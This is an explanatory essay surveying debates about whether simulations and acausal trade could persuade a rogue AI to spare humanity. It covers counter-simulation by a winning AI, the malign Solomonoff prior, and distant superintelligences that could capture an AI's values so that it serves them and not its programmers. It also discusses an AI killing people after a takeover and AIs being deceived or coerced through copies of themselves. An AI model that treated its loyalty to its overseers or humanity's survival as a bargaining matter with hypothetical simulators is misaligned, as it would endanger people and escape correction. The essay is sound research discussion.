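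People could try to solve this by building an updateless policy into their own AI before they knew whether they would succeed. Wei Dai opposes this even more strongly than he opposes following the theory himself, because an AI built to be updateless might never abandon the policy, even if it was mistaken.

Soares thinks a trade within the actual world is more likely to save anyone. A rogue AI could scan people's brains before it killed them and sell the scans to aliens it met later. Neither side would need to care about other possible worlds, and the AI could inspect the payment before handing over the scans. Some aliens might buy them out of kindness and give the people a place to live, but Soares warns that others would have reasons other than kindness.

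## When several simulators compete for the same agent

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposes that successful humans should reward simulated AIs for sparing people. Lucius Bushnaq objected in the discussion that a rogue AI that wins can run simulations too. Once the AI controls the universe, he argued, it could run more simulations of its own early days than humanity does, and let the copies in them pursue their goals undisturbed. The simulations would need only enough detail to fool a young AI.

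If humanity seldom wins, the AI can run far more copies across possible worlds than humanity can. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of winning and would run 1,000 copies of the AI, while the AI would run 999 copies of itself if it won. Out of every 100 possible worlds, one then contains 1,000 copies run by humans, and each of the other 99 contains the original and 999 copies run by the AI. An AI that counts instances across worlds should be 99 per cent sure that humans are not simulating it.

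The effect on an agent that adds up its copies' experiences is easy to calculate. Let the two kinds of world be equally likely. In one, humans run 1,000 copies and give each a reward worth 1 for complying. In the other, the original would lose 100 by complying, and its later self runs 999,000 copies and gives each a reward worth 1 for refusing. Complying is worth

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450

and refusing is worth 0.5 × 999,000, or 499,500. The agent refuses. With these numbers of copies, it would comply only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure that humans had won. Humanity could answer with a billion copies and the AI with a trillion, so the advantage goes to whoever can be expected to have more computing power.

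Matolcsi had considered a similar strategy, in which an AI that wants to survive might conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and grant every copy eternal life. He didn't know how to reason about this, but he thought such an AI should still spare the humans, because it would give up little by doing so and would improve its chances if humans are simulating it. That seems right as long as its later self rewards conquest and doesn't require it to destroy the Earth. A copy could then satisfy both simulators by leaving the Earth alone and taking everything else. Counter-simulation is a bigger obstacle to Matolcsi's more ambitious request, that the AI hand over power altogether.

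### Paying oneself

The same move doesn't work on a paperclip maximiser that cares only about the outer world. Its later self could promise ten planets to each of 999,000 copies that refuse, or 9.99 million planets in total. But after winning, it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so the promise adds nothing. Running the copies also uses a little matter that could have become paperclips. Similarly, the reservoir keeper would gain nothing from a reward of water that was already on its way to her farms.

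The extra copies do change what the maximiser believes about itself. Suppose humans have a 20 per cent chance of winning, and would then run one copy and give it ten planets if it spares humanity. An original that spares humanity would lose one planet. Without counter-simulation, the AI is 20 per cent sure that it is the humans' copy and 80 per cent sure that it is the original. If its later self would run 999,000 copies, the probability that it is the humans' copy falls to about one in four million, and the probability that it is the original falls to about one in a million. The odds between these two cases are still one to four, and in every other case its choice makes no difference to the number of paperclips. It therefore compares an expected gain of two planets with an expected loss of 0.8, each scaled down by the same factor, and still spares the humans.

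Bushnaq himself doubted that the arms race would be necessary, because a sensible paperclip maximiser would consider only humanity's chance of winning and how many extra paperclips humanity would provide in return. He compared this to Alice and Bob disputing a chocolate pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight, Bob can expect a slice roughly in proportion to his small chance of winning, and running simulations wouldn't make the slice bigger. Humanity's share might keep it alive for a billion years or only for one. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed, and he guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources.

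Counter-simulation undermines one of Matolcsi's reasons for running so many copies, which was to influence an AI that ignores small probabilities. A winning AI could lower the probability of being in a human simulation back to a level its younger self would ignore.

The later AI's promise to reward copies that refuse to comply may also have less effect than the first calculation suggests on an agent that counts everyone's experiences. If the copies complied, the later AI could use the computing set aside for their rewards to create other good experiences, so a young AI that foresaw this would lose nothing by complying. The rewards are an incentive only if the young AI cares especially about its own young copies or about the particular instance it is, or if a simulator with different values is offering them.

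### Outbidding the rival

Matolcsi replied to Bushnaq that a rival could run the simulations with few resources, but would also have to reward the copies that do as it asks, and offer larger rewards than humanity does. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't, since it would be giving up several planets to gain one.

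This answer works well when the agent wants planets. It is weaker when the agent wants its copies to have good lives, because a rival then has to offer the computing to run those lives. A rival AI that also values those lives for their own sake would hardly see the computing as a loss, so it might be willing to devote almost everything it had to them.

Soares pointed out that AIs in other branches could also bid without running any simulations. One AI might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned its last planet into staples. Unlike a promise from the maximiser's later self, this trade would produce paperclips that wouldn't otherwise exist. An outer-world agent can therefore face real competition for its cooperation, but the bidders compete by offering resources it values, and the number of copies doesn't matter.

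Greenblatt thought it would be "kind of insane" for an AI that wants resources to let the number of simulations sway it, and said such AIs "might get mugged for all their stuff". Consider an AI that wants planets, ignores any possibility it thinks less than 1 per cent likely, and would control a trillion planets if it were the original. A simulator has a one in a thousand chance of existing. If it exists, it runs a million copies of the AI and offers each copy one planet for giving up everything. The AI is 99.9 per cent sure that it is a copy, so it ignores the possibility that it is the original, and it accepts. In expectation, its policy gains 1,000 planets and loses 999 billion.

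An agent that does value its copies' experiences doesn't make this mistake when it accepts a promise, because it gets what it wants in return, but threats can still ruin it. After the keeper opens her sluice to spare 200 copies from a week of suffering, another simulator could run 2,000 copies and demand something worth 1,000 to the farms. Unless she has a policy of refusing, her losses are limited only by the simulators' computing power.

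Matolcsi accepted that an AI open to this kind of persuasion might eventually lose everything to other simulators. But he thought a successful humanity could easily be the first simulator the AI considered, so people would get their concession before anyone else made a demand. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, objected that fooling a young superintelligence would probably lead mature ones to retaliate.

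### Simulators who want opposite things

The reservoir keeper has to guess what her simulators want. Suppose one simulator rewards her copies for opening the sluice, and another, equally likely, gives the same reward to the same number of copies for leaving it shut. The two offers cancel, so she should act as she would if there were no simulators.

With many simulators, the rewards would almost never balance exactly. If 10,000 of them each tossed a coin to decide what to ask for, one side would typically outnumber the other by about a hundred. But the imbalance doesn't help the keeper if she has no idea which side is larger, since her expected gain from either choice is the same.

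A slight suspicion can be enough to upset the balance. Let n simulators each run N copies and give every copy that obeys a reward of b, and let s be the share of simulators that she expects to want the sluice open. By opening it she expects to gain nNb(2s − 1) more in rewards than by leaving it shut, so she opens it when

nNb(2s − 1) > c

With 10,000 simulators, 200 copies each, a reward of 1 and a loss of 100 to the farms, s has to exceed only 50.0025 per cent. An instantiation-weighted keeper could therefore hand over the farms' water based on a very weak guess about what strangers prefer. Outer-world payments follow the same formula, with x in place of b, but the simulators have to make two million real payments.

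People disagree about whether an agent could form even a weak guess. *Value Capture*, a post about using copies to mislead a superintelligence, drew the objection that an AI on Earth has no reason to attend to one distant simulator when it could imagine 10 to the power of 10³⁰ others. The reply was that simulators' wishes might not be spread evenly. If civilisations tend to make the same mistakes when they build AI, those AIs could fall into a few large clusters with similar values.

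The simulators might also agree on a request without communicating. Each could ask the agent to build a new superintelligence that gathers computing power, works out which simulators took part, and then pursues a mixture of their goals. The agent could comply without knowing what any simulator wants. However, this assumes that simulators with very different values would all settle on the same scheme and trust the new AI to divide the gains among them.

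Matolcsi also acknowledges that his own proposal could fail because there are many possible simulators. An AI that found many equally plausible reasons for someone to simulate it might just do what it already wanted to do. He considers this unlikely, because he doubts that many other hypotheses are as plausible as the one in which a successful humanity runs the simulation.

### Weighting instances by description length

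Copying is a powerful tactic when every instance counts as one. Some writers instead give each instance a weight that depends on how easy it is to describe. If L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that picks out an instance, its weight is roughly

w = 2⁻ᴸ

so each additional bit halves the weight. The program has to specify the laws of the universe and then say where in that universe the instance is.

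Adding copies may then not increase their total weight. Suppose the shortest way to pick out a copy is to describe the simulator's computer and give the copy's number in a list. With 1,024 copies, the number takes ten bits, so each copy has 1/1,024 of the weight a single copy would have, and all of them together weigh the same as one. More copies do add weight if the shortest description of each is its own set of coordinates, because running another copy elsewhere doesn't make those coordinates longer.

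A simulator can also give a copy more weight by making it easy to find. If a copy's description is ten bits shorter than the original's, perhaps because it runs on the largest computer in the galaxy, it weighs 1,024 times as much. For a keeper who uses these weights and gives the farmers the same weight as the original, one week of suffering for that copy would outweigh a loss of 100 to the farms. If the copy's description were ten bits longer than the original's, the simulator would need more than 102,400 such copies to outweigh the same loss. Rival simulators would therefore have reason to compete for conspicuous places to run copies, as well as over how many they run.

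The weights also depend on the programming language. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many mathematical purposes, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. There is no agreed way to choose the language.

Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about whether this way of counting favours the original. Soares argued that the description of a simulated AI has to identify the civilisation that runs it, and then pick one simulation out of the enormous number that civilisation could have run. Matolcsi replied that the description of an unsimulated AI also has to pick it out from an enormous number of possible planets and histories. Suppose evolved life keeps control of AI half the time, and whenever it does, it simulates two AIs that take over. A young AI that knows only this should be two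 thirds sure that it is in a simulation. If it then learns that its planet has a certain gravity and that its builders have two eyes, it should stay two thirds sure, because these details are equally unlikely whether or not it is simulated. Matolcsi's reply works if the simulators draw their examples from the same range of AIs that physics produces, which Soares doubted.

### Simulators inside a prior

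Description length can also determine what an agent believes. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols. It gives every possible program a weight, with shorter programs weighted more, and a string's probability increases with the total weight of the programs that produce it. To predict the next observation, an agent keeps the programs that match everything it has seen and adds up their weights for each possible continuation.

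In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign". Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings could evolve, and those beings might realise that agents elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions. They could simulate such an agent's universe, reproduce the agent's real observations up to an important decision, and then alter the simulation so that it gives predictions that suit them. The program that describes their universe would fit all the agent's evidence, and Xu notes that it could be the simplest explanation of that evidence if their universe is simpler than the agent's.

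Small differences in program length matter here too. If the honest program takes 1,000 bits and the simulators' program takes 995, the simulators' program has 32 times the weight and determines about 97 per cent of the prediction. An honest program has to specify whose observations it is producing. The simulators' program can leave this out, because the simulators can work out which observers are worth influencing. One estimate in the debate was that if only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this saves the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion, or about 50 bits. Their program still has to describe their own universe and specify where in it to read the output, and nobody knows whether it would be shorter overall than the honest one.

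Critics have also questioned whether the simulators could predict the agent well enough. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the author writes that the reasoning "never made sense" to them. The argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it take less computing power than using it. A reply to the post says such differences are common, since some algorithms solve a problem far more efficiently than others. This shows that the difference is possible, but not that beings in a simple universe could find an efficient enough algorithm.

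No physical machine can run the full Solomonoff calculation, so a real agent would have to approximate it. One sceptical commenter leaves open whether the argument would apply to an approximation. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he used to, because the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for being run on a computer inside the universe it predicts. He regards this as a mistake that simulators might exploit, but he still has many reservations.

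Matolcsi maintains in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument does not depend entirely on the Solomonoff prior. An agent that only counts instances of itself could face a similar problem. If it thinks that most instances with its evidence are in simulations, it should expect its next observation to be whatever the simulators would choose to show it.

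### Who is typing?

In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to an AI's goals. Suppose programmers build an AI to do what they want, and it identifies them as the people who cause the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many similar AIs that this one would think it was probably in a simulation, where the superintelligence causes the keystrokes. The AI might then conclude that the superintelligence is its programmer and try to serve it. Yudkowsky recommends avoiding designs that could put their builders in this kind of contest with a superintelligence.

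*Value Capture* describes a variant for an AI with two parts, a fixed function that says what is valuable and a search process that finds the best output. The distant simulator copies the search process and attaches a different value function, but makes every copy believe that it is serving the value function on Earth. The original search process then cannot be sure which function it should maximise. If it decides by the number of copies, it maximises the simulator's function. A search process that takes whatever function it finds as given would be immune, because the copies would also pursue the goals of the AI on Earth.

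Both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's arguments apply to an agent that values its own inputs. AIXI maximises the reward on its input channel and predicts that reward with the universal prior. If the simulators' program has 97 per cent of the weight and predicts a large reward for opening the sluice, AIXI opens it. The reward would really arrive in the simulation, so the simulators don't need to deceive AIXI about what it values. If AIXI counted instances instead, they could get the same result by running more copies.

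### What outer-world values protect

Outer-world values remove the part of this exposure that comes from wanting inputs, because the outer-world keeper does not value a reward inside a simulation. If she also recognises that the program with 97 per cent of the weight describes a simulation, she can largely ignore it, because nothing she does with the sluice affects any real farm if that program is true. She can then decide on the basis of the other 3 per cent, unless the simulators offer a reward in the outer world.

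But she may have no way to recognise it. Suppose she relies on a machine that forecasts rainfall with the universal prior and reports only the result. It forecasts a storm tomorrow that will burst the dam unless she opens the sluice tonight. She opens it to protect the farms, but no storm comes and the water is lost. The simulators have influenced her by controlling a belief about the outer world, without offering her anything. Caring more about the farms makes her readier to act on the false forecast.

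The keeper's goals can also be vulnerable if she has to work out what they are. If she wants whatever the farmers' association wants, and identifies the association by the letters she receives, she has the same problem as Yudkowsky's AI. She could protect herself by assuming she is the original when she works out what the association wants, and ignoring what the letters would mean in a simulation. In a discussion of this kind of attack, one participant argued that an unsimulated AI that always behaved as if it were outside a simulation would recover its true goals, whatever happened to its copies. This defence is sensible if the AI's design lets it separate what its evidence would mean outside a simulation from what it would mean inside one.

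### Valuing only what being switched on adds

Armstrong proposed a way to stop an agent from trading with distant parties at all. A random event determines whether the agent is switched on, and the agent values only the extra utility that results from its being switched on. Distant parties can't observe the event, so they have to make the same offer and deliver the same reward either way. The agent therefore gives that reward no weight.

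Suppose a machine controls the keeper's sluice. Opening it costs the farms 100, and a distant party will irrigate land worth 200 if it predicts that the machine would open the sluice when on. If the machine is on and opens the sluice, the total is 200 − 100, or 100. If the machine is off, the distant party makes the same prediction and still irrigates the land, so the total is 200. Being on therefore makes things worse by 100. If the machine were the kind that refuses, both totals would be zero, so it refuses.

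Armstrong realised that simulation defeats this arrangement. A simulator controls the random event inside its simulation, so it can see whether the simulated machine is on and irrigate the land only if it is. For a copy, being switched on and opening the sluice then adds the full 200. A machine that isn't sure whether it is a copy opens the sluice when

200d > 100(1 − d)

where d is its credence that it is one. The condition holds whenever d is above one third.

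Armstrong next proposed writing the laws of physics into the agent's goal. An agent that wants human flourishing would then want it only in a universe that roughly obeys known physics, will last for trillions of years, and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation that met these conditions would be indistinguishable from the real world, and he was content for the agent to value the people in it.

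The drawback is that the agent would ignore any evidence that its understanding of physics was wrong. If the voice of a god boomed from every electron, the agent would attribute it to an unlikely quantum fluke. To reduce this problem, Armstrong suggested multiplying the agent's utility in each world by a measure of how realistic that world is, close to 1 for ordinary worlds and much lower for miraculous ones. The agent wouldn't plan for strange worlds in advance, but it could still function in one once it had good evidence of being there.

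### A prior against being simulated

Armstrong noted that if the agent can't affect the realism measure, multiplying utilities by that measure is equivalent to changing the agent's prior probabilities. The agent's designers could therefore get the same behaviour by building in a belief that it probably isn't in a simulation. He added that the total probability of the realistic worlds should be much higher than that of the simulated ones, and that ordinary events shouldn't change their relative probability much.

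The limit applies to the simulated worlds as a whole, so if they have a total probability of 1 per cent, a selfish agent stays 99 per cent sure that it is the original however many copies anyone runs. A threat of torture would work only if torture were more than 99 times as bad as what the agent would lose by giving in. Armstrong also wanted the agent's utility to have an upper limit that the agent could nearly reach, so that a small probability of an enormous payoff couldn't sway it. To resist threats, the agent would also need a lower limit on its utility.

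An instantiation-weighted keeper needs such a limit even more. She gives the simulator's world a probability of only 1 per cent, but if it is actual, all of the copies suffer. With a harm of 1 to each copy and a loss of 100 to the farms, she gives in when

0.01 × N > 0.99 × 100

which requires more than 9,900 copies. The prior has made the threat more expensive without blocking it.

The prior can also make an agent reject good offers. The paperclip maximiser in the earlier example could gain ten planets if it is a copy and lose one if it is the original. If the true chance of a human victory is 20 per cent, accepting is worth 1.2 planets on average. A maximiser whose prior holds that chance at 1 per cent expects to gain 0.1 planets and lose 0.99, so it turns the offer down.

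The agent's beliefs may also be badly wrong. In a discussion of how to limit an AI's impact, one commenter considered giving the AI a low prior probability of being in a simulation but wasn't sure how to do it. If almost all such AIs were in simulations, the prior would mislead almost all of them, and the commenter doubted that anyone could rely on an AI so deluded about where it was. The false belief might affect its other reasoning in ways its designers hadn't foreseen.

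An outer-world agent whose copies have no influence outside the simulation can resist the threat without the false belief, but a selfish agent needs that belief to resist. If there are 999 copies and the simulator carries out its threat, all 1,000 instances believe they are safe because of the prior, but 999 of them are about to suffer.
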